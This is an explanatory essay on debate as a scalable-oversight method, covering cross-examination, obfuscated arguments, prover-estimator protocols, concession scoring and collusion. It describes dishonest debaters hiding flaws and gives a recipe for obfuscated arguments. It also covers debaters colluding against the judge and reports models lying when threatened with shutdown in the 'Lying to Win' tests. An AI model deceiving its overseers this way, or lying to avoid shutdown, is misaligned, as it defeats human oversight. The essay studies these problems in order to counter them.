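The argument needs the strong assumption that the honest debater knows what the copies would answer without asking them, because the record has far too many entries to ask about. Barnes and colleagues assume this because the two debaters are copies of each other and so know everything the other knows. One reader objected that if two copies of a person each had to solve a different puzzle as fast as possible, each would work on their own and learn little about the other's. Someone replied that the debaters could share a network's internal activations as well as its weights, which would be more like consulting one model twice. They added that this was a smaller uncertainty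 than whether anything along these lines would work at all.

The result also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that real models might not be able to follow the winning strategy, and that dishonest debaters might gain an advantage if computing power were limited. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the argument. For a long legal contract, a person might have to look at only a few sentences. The protocols require models that can write out their reasoning in a form that people could check with enough time and care.

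Theorists now often use "cross-examination" in a narrower sense, for a debate in which one side sets out a computation and the other accepts each step or names one as wrong. Holland and colleagues study a version where debater A states at each step how likely the next result is. Debater B can accept that probability and let the computation continue, or stop and dispute it. The judge then rules on the disputed probability alone, and whoever is right about it wins. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for a computation that is a circuit of simple logical operations, the number of checks the judge makes need grow no faster than the logarithm of the circuit's size. For a million operations, the judge would make some small multiple of twenty checks.

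Under these protocols, an objector can't simply contradict the opponent, but has to name a step, and loses if that step is correct. But like the original game, the protocols rely on a judge who never misjudges a small step.

### Substitutes for human debaters

OpenAI's debaters were people, so no one could save copies of them. Barnes and colleagues instead devised two procedures meant to create the same incentives.

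One form of cross-examination relies on good faith. When an opponent's answer surprises a debater, both go back to the round that the question was about. The opponent confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there, so the questioner can choose different moves. Once a debate runs to the end without anyone going back, each debater has been able to predict every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as both committing to their answers beforehand. In principle, the replays could take exponentially long, and a losing debater could keep going back to avoid defeat. The team thought it was fair to ask people to play in good faith because it was testing a mechanism intended for machines.

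The other procedure, untested at the time, uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. Both debaters can explain what they mean in notes that the judge doesn't see. If Alice suspects that Bob has tailored an answer to the later debate, she challenges it. Bob's partner reads the debate and notes only up to the relevant text, then answers the same question. Alice's partner reads everything, sees both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. The two answers should look different only if Bob used what he had learned after that point.

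Readers soon pointed out that a guess between two answers is right half the time, so a team with a 20 per cent chance of convincing the judge could raise it to 50 per cent by making a groundless challenge. One reader suggested asking a yes-or-no question instead, with Alice winning only if Bob and his partner disagree. But Alice could ask something so obscure that two honest partners might well disagree, and dishonest partners could agree to say yes to everything. Reversing the wording of the question for one partner would catch that trick, unless they noticed the reversal.

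The team reported that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples but, as with its other rules, gave no figures.

### Tests on language models

Experiments with language models have tested parts of this mechanism. One reader of OpenAI's writeup compared the dishonest debater to a player in a guessing game who secretly changes the word whenever the guesser gets close. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this in *Lying to Win*. They told a model to secretly choose an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and to stick to it. After some yes-or-no questions about the object, they copied the conversation once for each remaining possibility and asked about a different one in each copy. A model that had kept to its choice would say yes in exactly one copy, so a model that said no in all of them had contradicted itself, even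 though each denial would have looked fine on its own.

They ran about 300 games in each condition. With only the rules of the game, none of the three models ever denied every object.

| Model | Denied everything when told that a "yes" would lose the game | Denied everything when told that losing meant shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.28% | 26.72% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.32% | 42.00% |

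This is good evidence that copies can expose a pure denier, and the questioner needs no expert knowledge to do it. It also suggests that some models will deny everything if the stakes seem high enough. But the game had no judge and no opposing debater, and the researchers had a complete list of the possible answers, which isn't available for most arguments.

An older experiment, *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), tested whether questioning can reveal false claims in general. One language model made a factual claim, and another questioned it for up to five rounds before deciding whether the claim was correct. In most of the tests, the version that took the majority verdict of three examinations caught more than 70 per cent of the false claims, and at least about 80 per cent of the claims it rejected were false.

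With GPT-3 in both roles, removing follow-up questions lowered a combined score for precision and coverage from 78.0 to 68.3 on one set of questions. But a single examination with follow-ups scored only 68.5 on that set, so the higher score probably came from repeating the examination and taking a vote.

The model under examination could see the earlier questions and answers, so it had more opportunity to keep its answers consistent than OpenAI's isolated copies would. But when Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations, they found that in about 80 per cent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the other model had given at least one false answer, a failure that had little to do with strategy. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six) and said eight again when asked. The researchers suspected that some models hold consistent sets of false beliefs,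 which leaves an examiner no inconsistency to find.

Useful cross-examination also depends on good questions. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that breaks a model's explanation into simple statements and turns them into yes-or-no questions. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers. When asked who is giving, a model writes that the Jewish guest is giving items but then answers "the Sikh person". The system's question is whether donating items means giving them.

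Human raters gave full marks to questions that could expose a contradiction and came with the correct expected answer. The best version of the system earned full marks 45.0 per cent of the time, against 38.3 per cent for a language model writing questions unaided, but it failed more often to produce a usable question. The test used only twenty starting questions and did not measure whether the generated questions helped anyone judge. Explanations with more sentences led to better questions. A contrarian debater who says very little therefore gives this kind of examiner little material for questions, and the examiner has to bring its own, as Bob did when he asked for the two halves of the sum.

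### When consistent answers don't help

Barnes and colleagues suspected that if a dishonest strategy could beat cross-examination, it would probably combine evasion with inconsistency. A debater could complain that every question is badly framed, and sometimes the complaint would be justified. The judge then has to decide whether refusing to answer is reasonable, which may take the same knowledge the judge lacked to begin with. Questioning also doesn't help an honest debater who can't find the flaw even in a fully specified argument.

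Letting debaters choose which answers to show also lets a dishonest debater exploit careless wording. Suppose an honest debater's copies word one answer in ten carelessly. An opponent who asks ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one careless answer, which it can present as a contradiction. One reader worried about honest arguments that use the same symbol for two quantities, but thought the context would usually make the meaning clear. Showing the judge all ten answers would make it clear that a careless answer was unusual, but would give the judge more to read.

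The rules may also produce strange behaviour in training. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with one another but the opponent can't predict what they will say. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose unless they make the same move. The other team can work out any rule that teammates follow, but teammates who choose at random match only a third of the time. The team thought such a game has no equilibrium, so training might never settle down.

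Honest copies can avoid this problem by all telling the truth, which they don't need to arrange in secret. Dishonest copies can also avoid it by all repeating a familiar falsehood. In Hobbhahn's case where accepted physics is wrong, the dishonest debater's copies can all answer from the textbook, so they will agree with one another and the judge will agree with them.

The opponent in 1800 has an even easier task. If the traveller asks copies of the opponent whether electricity can carry pictures across a continent, every copy says no. Cross-examination has then fixed the opponent's premises, but the judge already held them. If the opponent said yes by mistake, the rules would tell the judge to treat the claim as true. But the judge's only reason to accept a claim they find incredible would be that two strangers agree on it, and they might still hold it against the traveller in the final round.

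## What if neither debater can find the flaw?

By late 2020, Barnes and Christiano had rules against evasion, ambiguity and stalling. Dishonest debaters could still win by giving long arguments in which only a few steps were false and nobody, not even the debater, knew which. *Debate update* calls these obfuscated arguments. Cross-examination doesn't help against them, because the dishonest debater can state every step clearly and stick to it.

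An honest debater with good reasons for the opposite answer knows that an obfuscated argument must contain a mistake, but the most they can truthfully say is "there is a mistake somewhere, but I can't say where". A contrarian can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls sound and the other doesn't. Any step the judge checks will hold if the argument is correct, and almost any step will hold if it is obfuscated.

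### RSA-2048 from both sides

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that a number like this isn't prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find the two primes quickly. Suppose the debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself.

The dishonest debater says it has none. They pick some large number X and make two claims:

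1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could always tell which side of X to attack could keep halving the range and find a factor after about a thousand halvings. Nobody can do that, so the honest debater can say only that one of the claims must be wrong.

The honest debater argues that a primality test has shown the number to be composite. They defend the test with a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and it implies that the test is always right about composite numbers. The dishonest debater replies that one of these steps must be wrong, but admits to not knowing which. If both sides keep expanding their arguments, the judge eventually reaches a single small claim that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct.

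Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could point out that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so an able opponent who can't find a mistake probably has no case. The strength of that inference depends on how likely the opponent would be to find a flaw if there were one. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that an argument contains a flaw. If an able opponent would find nine out of ten such flaws, but doesn't find one, that chance falls to about 9 per cent. If the opponent would find only one in a hundred, the chance hardly changes, and the vague objection is as strong as it was before.

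So the judge needs to know how easy a flaw would be to find. An expert may have a sense of this but be unable to justify it to a layperson. Experts can also miss flaws for years, as mathematicians have with some incorrect proofs.

### How to build one

A debater can use this recipe to defend an answer whether or not it is true. The debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that assuming it when it is false would help prove the answer. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these two claims with the same recipe. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to prove almost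 anything.

An example in formal logic shows how well this hides the flaw. Let F be the false claim, and let A be a statement with an even chance of being true. The debater asserts "A" and "if A, then F". The second assertion is false if A is true; otherwise the first is. Splitting each assertion again with another uncertain statement gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The debater doesn't need to know which it is. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, so an opponent who picks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one.

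### What happened in the physics debates

Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each, the early splits gave no hint of which half contained the mistake, and the researchers saw no easy way to find it except by looking at every claim.

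A judge can't identify these arguments by length alone, because honest ones can be long too. When the team wrote out honest arguments for comparison, two already had around 30 claims each with less than half the argument expanded. The largest disagreement over a lowest-level claim was between a probability of about 100 per cent and one of 96 per cent. To favour the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim, which the team thought was probably unreasonable. The writer of another honest argument expected to lose if the judge looked at one particular claim, because they hadn't thought enough about which quotations could support it.

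Honest arguments get this long because the judge lacks the expert's concepts. A physicist may reach an answer in a few steps by relying on ideas and instincts that have worked before. A layperson needs a separate argument for each of those steps, and the full argument may look nothing like the reasoning that convinced the physicist. The physicist may then be no better than anyone else at finding a flaw in it. The less the judge shares with the debaters, the more steps there are where a mistake could go unnoticed, or where a contrarian could claim there is one.

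One reader suggested a separate debate about whether an argument is of this suspicious kind. Someone replied that this was the obvious next step, but that the expert's only reason for suspicion might be that they had solved many physics problems and this approach felt messy. Another reader thought the problem starts earlier, because people with opposed worldviews won't agree on whether a step is valid.

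The evidence comes from the team's own attempts. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and they gave no success rates. Still, they concluded that their method had a serious problem, even though they had good reason to want it to work. They thought a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it fail. In UK AISI's safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues later listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs.

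### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, relies on arguments that are small enough to write out in full. In its simplest version, Alice writes out every step and Bob has to say which one is wrong, so he can't just say there is a mistake somewhere.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version deals with uncertain judgements:

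1. At each step, Alice states how likely a person would be to say yes.
2. Alice and Bob together produce a random number that neither of them controls. It determines, with the probability Alice stated, which answer the argument continues with.
3. Bob either lets the step stand or stops the debate there.
4. If he stops it, the judge samples human judgements on that step, and Alice loses if her figure was too far off. If he never stops it, her final result stands.

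For example, Alice might be reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She says there is a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the methods of one study. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if roughly three quarters of them see the flaw.

The honest debater must be able to carry out the argument and predict human judgements along the way. The protocol also assumes that small errors don't add up too much. If no single judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ, for some number K. The correct side then wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

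The number of human judgements grows with K² and can be very large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of the disputed step, though a version the team checked by computer uses different constants.

This protocol stops the liar in the RSA example, who would have to write out more divisions than any computer could perform. But it also stops an honest debater whose argument is too long to write down, even though recursion was supposed to make such arguments usable. For a large piece of software, the debater would have to document in full why every part works. *Debate is efficient with your time* shows how little of a debate the judge needs to inspect. This saves the judge effort but doesn't help a debater who can't find the flaw.

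### Putting a price on doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras brought recursion back in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their protocol, Bob only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, whereas in earlier protocols he had to choose which one to attack. Alice then has to find the error in his estimates.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely the answer is to be "yes".
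2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the question into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities settles each sub-claim for the moment. If the result points to a different figure for the original question than the one Bob gave, Alice gains or loses in proportion to the gap, depending on whether she named the right direction.
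5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat the process on it.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw. Alice has to supply the relevant evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor it.

Suppose Alice claims that the answer is yes because ten sub-claims are all true, and the judge has time to check only one. Exactly one sub-claim is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to guess, and he would pick the false one one time in ten. If the debate went three rounds, with the chosen claim split into ten each time, he would find the flaw one time in a thousand.

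Under the new rules, Bob says that the answer is no and that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false, which gives each of them a probability of 0.9. Alice picks one and says that 0.9 is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1. One time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Now suppose all ten sub-claims are true, Alice knows it, and Bob makes the same objection. She picks any sub-claim, says 0.9 is too low, and gains 0.1 every time. The full protocol also gives Alice a small bonus if a draw from Bob's opening probability matches her answer. When the claim is split only once, into ten sub-claims, the bonus is 0.01.

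| Alice's claim | Bob's response | Alice's average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | Accepts it and all ten sub-claims | 0.01 |
| True | "One of the ten is false" | 0.10 |
| False, flaw hidden from both | "One of the ten is false" | 0 |

Bob's score is the negative of Alice's. He loses ten times as many points for doubting a true claim as for accepting it, and none for doubting a false one. Bob can still say "there is a mistake somewhere", but he has to attach a number to that claim, and he loses points if the number is wrong.

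The penalty for groundless doubt has to be large enough, though. Suppose Alice's true answer rests on 1,000 sub-claims that must all hold, and the bonus is still 0.01. Bob says that one of them is false and gives each a probability of 0.999. Alice can now gain only 0.001, which is less than Bob would have lost by agreeing with her, so he again does better by doubting without grounds.

The protocol's guarantee that a true answer wins therefore holds only if Alice's argument is stable. An argument is stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. An argument that needs all q of its parts has ρ = q. An argument from a majority can have a much smaller ρ. If a drug worked in two thirds of its studies, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to change the majority,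 so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

Alice also has to know the answer to every sub-claim she raises. In return, an honest Alice averages at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ over a debate with d rounds of splitting, whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average close to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. This holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and assumes that Alice settles on a strategy before Bob finds a good response to it.

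Bob doesn't have to find flaws, but his probabilities must be good enough that Alice can't, on average, tell them from the truth. The bound on his computing effort contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims and more than a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct him, because that procedure consults the true answers at every step.

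A false answer loses whether or not the argument for it is stable. But a true answer also loses if Alice can't find a stable argument for it, because Bob can win by casting slight doubt on each of many sub-claims. The designers accept this because the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical steps in Lean, a language that a computer can check, and use debate for evidence that doesn't depend so precisely on every part.

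*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on the Alignment Forum. Beth Barnes replied that the technical work impressed her but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. The original version of the main theorem also defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the July 2026 revision as coauthors.

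### Objecting that an argument is fragile

The three of them also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. Li and colleagues let Bob make only one kind of objection, and he has to back it with a calculation:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must add up to the claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once.
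3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. At the bottom, a person checks the last sub-claim. Alice wins if she was right about it.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some assumption, and identifies 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have about a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't. If Alice had claimed only 50 of the 99, a single mistake would have overturned the majority, and Bob could have shown that her argument was too fragile.

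Bob therefore needs to understand only how the argument fits together. Alice needs to know the answers and find a way of splitting the question that isn't too sensitive. If she does both, she always wins. If her answer is false, each debate has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing it. With ρ = 4 and four levels, that is 1 in 256, so a thousand debates would have about a 98 per cent chance of exposing it at least once. The full argument could have 99⁴ claims at the bottom, or about 96 million.

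Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one works on every individual question, and Bob's best strategy doesn't depend on Alice's. That should make it easier to train. It also leaves almost no room for a contrarian, because Bob can't deny anything and can only show that an argument is fragile or ask about a part of it.

Fragile true arguments still lose, and Li and colleagues prove that better rules of the same kind would not prevent this. Any method that can use human judgement only by asking it questions needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to find the flaw. For an argument that fails if any step fails, this means checking more or less everything.

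The protocol also depends on shared premises. Everyone has to agree at the start on a simple rule for how sub-claims support a claim, such as "believe what most of the correct papers say". People who disagree about whether published papers are good evidence would have to settle that first, and the protocol doesn't help them do it.

When an argument is robust, the judge may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements in them are wrong. They show that, for these computations, a judge can question a single AI system and spot-check some of the judgements. If up to one per cent of the judgements can be wrong, their most efficient method needs some fixed multiple of a hundred checks. They see using one system as an advantage, since debate requires two equally able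 systems, one of them truthful. But their method needs an exact description of the computation in advance, which most arguments in ordinary language don't have.

### Can debaters learn to play these games?

A protocol that rewards honesty can still be hard to learn. Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover (Alice's role) and the estimator (Bob's) started as the same model, with about one billion parameters, and the researchers later tried models with three and eight billion. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The researchers updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, roughly following the theory.

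Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was negative or close to zero, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave every sub-claim a probability near 0.5.

According to the paper's abstract, the agents converged on "degenerate strategies" that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. The second description fits the results better, because a prover that barely changed can't have learned to exploit the estimator. The rules should penalize an estimator that assigns a probability of 0.5 to everything, since a prover that knew a sub-claim was true would gain 0.5 by saying so. But the penalty works only if the prover knows more than the estimator,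 and this prover apparently couldn't tell which sub-claims were true, so the estimator lost little.

These results are evidence against this way of training but provide little evidence about the theory, which does not claim that ordinary training would find the equilibrium. Guan and Hou also left out much of what the theory is about. They used shallow debates, did not measure obfuscation, and trained the estimator to match the judge's labels instead of to beat the prover. They agree that they haven't refuted the protocol, but argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale. That is hard to establish with models this small, and they themselves list model size among the likely causes.

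*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that debaters may not know how the judge will rule. The earlier theory assumes they do. In the paper's model, they have to learn this from a series of verdicts, without ever being told the correct answers.

In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly. The proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments, one strong and one weak, but neither debater knows which is which. If the argument is the strong one, the judge rules correctly whatever the responder says, but if it is the weak one, the judge adopts whichever answer the responder names.

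If a responder is judged by how many rounds it loses in the worst case, every strategy is equally good, including always agreeing with the proposer, because a proposer with the right answer and the strong argument always wins. But one time in four, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the responder always agrees, that proposer wins every round and never changes its mind, so the average number of mistakes over T rounds is at least T/4.

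Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the losses that a responder could have avoided, which they call its regret. The best responder by this standard always names the opposite answer. This constant contradiction is useful here because it reduces the average number of mistakes to at most 1.5, however long the game lasts. It also beats the right answer when the proposer uses the weak argument, but that only pushes the proposer to try the strong one. A responder trained to win as often as possible would probably also learn to disagree, so the example is weaker evidence against ordinary win-or-lose rewards than it first appears.

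According to the same paper, the judge's errors can cause disproportionately many mistakes by the debaters. Suppose cooperating debaters make at most d mistakes while learning from a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, in some cases they make on the order of k × d mistakes. With d = 10, five wrong verdicts could lead to about fifty mistakes. In standard online learning, where the learner eventually sees the right answers, the number of extra mistakes roughly matches the number of wrong labels.

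In another example, opposed debaters who minimise their regret can still be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. A cooperative responder still raises objections, but only to help the judge reach the right verdict. Lechner and colleagues think developers should explore training debaters to cooperate. But their result assumes that both debaters want the right answer, which is what debate was supposed to bring about. A developer can't just reward debaters for being right, because in this setting nobody reveals when they are.

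## Does it help to let debaters concede?

If only the final verdict counts, a debater who expects to lose has no reason to stop arguing. Even a false objection with a 5 per cent chance of working is better for the debater than conceding. Training debaters to cooperate, as Lechner and colleagues suggest, would remove this motive, but developers would need a way to reward cooperation. Demski proposed changing the scores so that a losing debater scores higher by conceding. Other researchers have dropped the contest and asked both AI systems to look for the answer together.

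### Two points off for losing an argument

Demski set out his scoring in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay he wrote after his question about judging. The game goes like this:

1. Alice makes a proposal.
2. Bob rebuts it or concedes, and they continue in turn. After each turn there is some chance that the debate ends.
3. The judge assesses each new statement as if nobody were going to answer it.
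4. A debater whose rebuttal looks decisive gains 1 point, and the other debater loses 2. Conceding, or saying something unconvincing, earns 0.

In Demski's example, someone has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. Alice suggests buying a kitten. Bob objects that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. The judge is convinced, so Bob gains 1 and Alice loses 2. Alice replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. Now she gains 1 and Bob loses 2, and he concedes. Both finish on −1, whereas both would have finished on 0 if Bob had conceded straight away.

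The scheme assumes that every bad argument, including a bad rebuttal, has a rebuttal the judge will accept. Demski wasn't sure of this but thought it a reasonable conjecture, because it's hard to say what would make an argument bad if nobody could explain the problem. It had bothered him that recursion makes the judge trust some claims just because nobody challenged them, and his scheme avoids this. The tradeoff is that he expected the game to handle only questions like those in NP, where a person can check the justification for an answer directly.

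The penalty has to be larger than the gain because the debate may end before anyone exposes a lie. Suppose it ends after each turn with probability 0.1, and Bob is sure to expose a false rebuttal if he gets another turn. Alice can concede and get 0, or she can lie. With a penalty of 1, the lie earns her on average

1 − 0.9 × 1 = +0.1,

so she should lie. With a penalty of 2, it earns

1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8,

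so she should concede. This ignores later turns, in which either debater might gain or lose more points.

Because points accumulate, a debater who has lied once has no extra reason to lie again. Both debaters are also supposed to be honest, so if developers could detect lying inside a neural network, they could punish it. If the game instead required Bob to disagree with a correct answer, they would be punishing him for following the rules. But honest debaters concede as soon as they can, so they get little practice at exposing lies.

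### Debaters who spare each other

In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Vojtěch Kovařík had already argued against making debate less competitive. He sees debate as a way to help a person spot flaws in an AI system's proposal, which requires that the other system always gains by pointing them out.

In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Raising it would improve the debater's chance of winning by 5 per cent, but has a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. The debater should raise the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but keep quiet if it means that both debaters lose.

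To see why, suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the debater starts with an even chance of winning. Raising the flaw confuses the judge 10 per cent of the time and otherwise increases the debater's chance of winning to 55 per cent. Raising it is therefore worth 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09 if confusion means a draw, but 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01 if it means that both debaters lose. Keeping quiet is worth 0 either way.

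Kovařík thought that almost any rule that doesn't fully oppose the debaters' rewards would create a similar conflict, because they would have to weigh exposing a flaw against protecting their combined reward. He suggested testing a new rule by imagining the debaters as greedy, very clever people and asking whether the rule would give them a conflict of interest.

In Demski's game, every successful rebuttal reduces the debaters' combined score by a point, so together they do best if nobody objects to anything. He compared this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by harming the other but both do better if neither does. He wasn't very worried about deliberate collusion, though. The judge scores every statement as it comes, so developers could train debaters to care only about how the judge scores their latest statement and the reply to it. Debaters trained that way should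 take any point they can get immediately.

Bob may also keep quiet out of caution. Suppose Alice has opened with a lie and Bob knows how to expose it. If he does, there is a probability r that Alice, given another turn, will find a false reply that convinces the judge. Bob's true rebuttal is then worth

1 − 0.9 × 2 × r.

If r is 0.7, speaking up is worth −0.26 to Bob, so he does better to concede to a lie. With a penalty of 1, it would be worth +0.37 and he would speak up. The larger penalty that stops Alice from lying can therefore also stop Bob from telling the truth. When Shah raised this problem in the comments, Demski agreed that it was "really bad", because the chance of a convincing false reply would have to stay below about 50 per cent in every case.

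### What Demski conceded

Demski wanted softer scores because he feared that almost any argument, true or false, might have a rebuttal that fools the judge. A losing debater could then keep arguing forever, and the result would depend on who had the last word. The loser wouldn't concede, because an even chance of winning is better than a certain loss.

Shah replied that if every argument has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only stable strategy, because those reactions don't distinguish true arguments from false ones. If some honest arguments can't be convincingly rebutted, and debates are long enough to reach them, honesty also wins under ordinary zero-sum scoring.

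Demski added a note to his essay conceding that he hadn't given much of an argument for the new scoring. He still thought false rebuttals might be harder to find than true ones during training, even if both always exist. But then a liar would run out of false rebuttals with or without the new scoring, and he concluded that the situation would have to be "pretty weird" for his scoring to be useful.

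Demski's scoring handles some bare contradictions. If Alice gives her total of 92 without reasons, Bob can score by pointing that out. A denial that the judge finds unconvincing earns nothing. But a judge in 1800 would probably find the claim that pictures can't travel through wires decisive. The traveller would lose two points at once, and could win one back only with an explanation that this judge found just as decisive.

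An opponent can also object without addressing the argument. In another of Demski's examples, Alice shows that 2 + 2 is 4 by breaking the sum into smaller steps. Bob says it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. Alice asks which of her steps is wrong. Bob says he doesn't know, since her full argument might be huge, and asks which of his steps she disputes. If the debate follows his argument, he can keep splitting it into more steps and never reach the contradiction. The symmetric rules that Shah preferred would help more with this problem than any change to the scores.

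### When opposed debaters reach the truth

Kovařík and Carey keep the debaters' interests fully opposed but allow for small wins and large ones. In their game of revealing facts, each debater first answers with a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a claim is true, and the judge also ends with a number. A debater's score is the opponent's distance from the judge's number minus its own. If Alice says 0.9, Bob says 0.4 and the judge ends at 0.8, Alice scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and Bob scores −0.3. A debater therefore gains by predicting what the judge will believe after the argument, whether or not that belief is true.

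The honest side loses its guarantee once the answer depends on more facts than one debater has turns, and even one extra fact can make the result as wrong as possible. Suppose each debater has N turns and a claim is true only if N + 1 conditions hold, all of which do. Alice can reveal N of them. Bob only has to avoid revealing the last one, so he can spend the whole debate on irrelevant facts. In the worst case, the judge gives the last condition no chance of holding and becomes certain that the claim is false. Alice would have done better to say at the start that the claim was false. Bob wins without revealing anything relevant, though neither debater has lied, and this is about as close as the model gets to a bare contradiction.

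Questions about whether a number is odd or even cause a different problem. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of lamps are on, and neither debater has enough turns to reveal every lamp without the other's help. If each lamp is equally likely to be on or off, seeing all but one still leaves the judge at 50 per cent. Either debater can keep one lamp hidden, so the best answer is 50 per cent however the lamps are set. If the judge expects nearly all the lamps to be off, each lit lamp revealed switches the judge from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other.

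A debater can also stall by revealing a fact that seems to ruin the opponent's case until other facts explain it. If Alice and Bob each have ten turns and reveal one fact per turn, and each apparent problem takes three facts to explain, Bob can use up nine of Alice's turns with three of his own.

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for such failures by reversing the speaking order. Suppose both debaters argue as well as they can, and the judge ends at 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other. Every answer between those figures is then equally good for the debaters, so at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the truth. Choosing the order at random makes the debate fair to the debaters but doesn't reduce the error.

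Debates work much better when each fact is independent evidence. The judge can then add up the shifts in log-odds, both debaters reveal their strongest facts first, and only one answer is optimal. The judge can also end the debate once the trailing debater can't catch up, without waiting for a concession. For example, if Bob needs another 2 units of log-odds to overtake Alice, but his last fact was worth 0.5 and he has three turns left, he can gain at most 1.5.

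These results require a judge who starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each fact is. Kovařík and Carey recommend that later work study judges who don't. They also repeat the warning about collusion, which they sum up as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

### Looking for the crux

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues let either AI system adopt the other's answer. They adapted their method, Disagreement Resolution, from "double crux", a technique for settling disagreements between people. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught double crux at workshops on reasoning.

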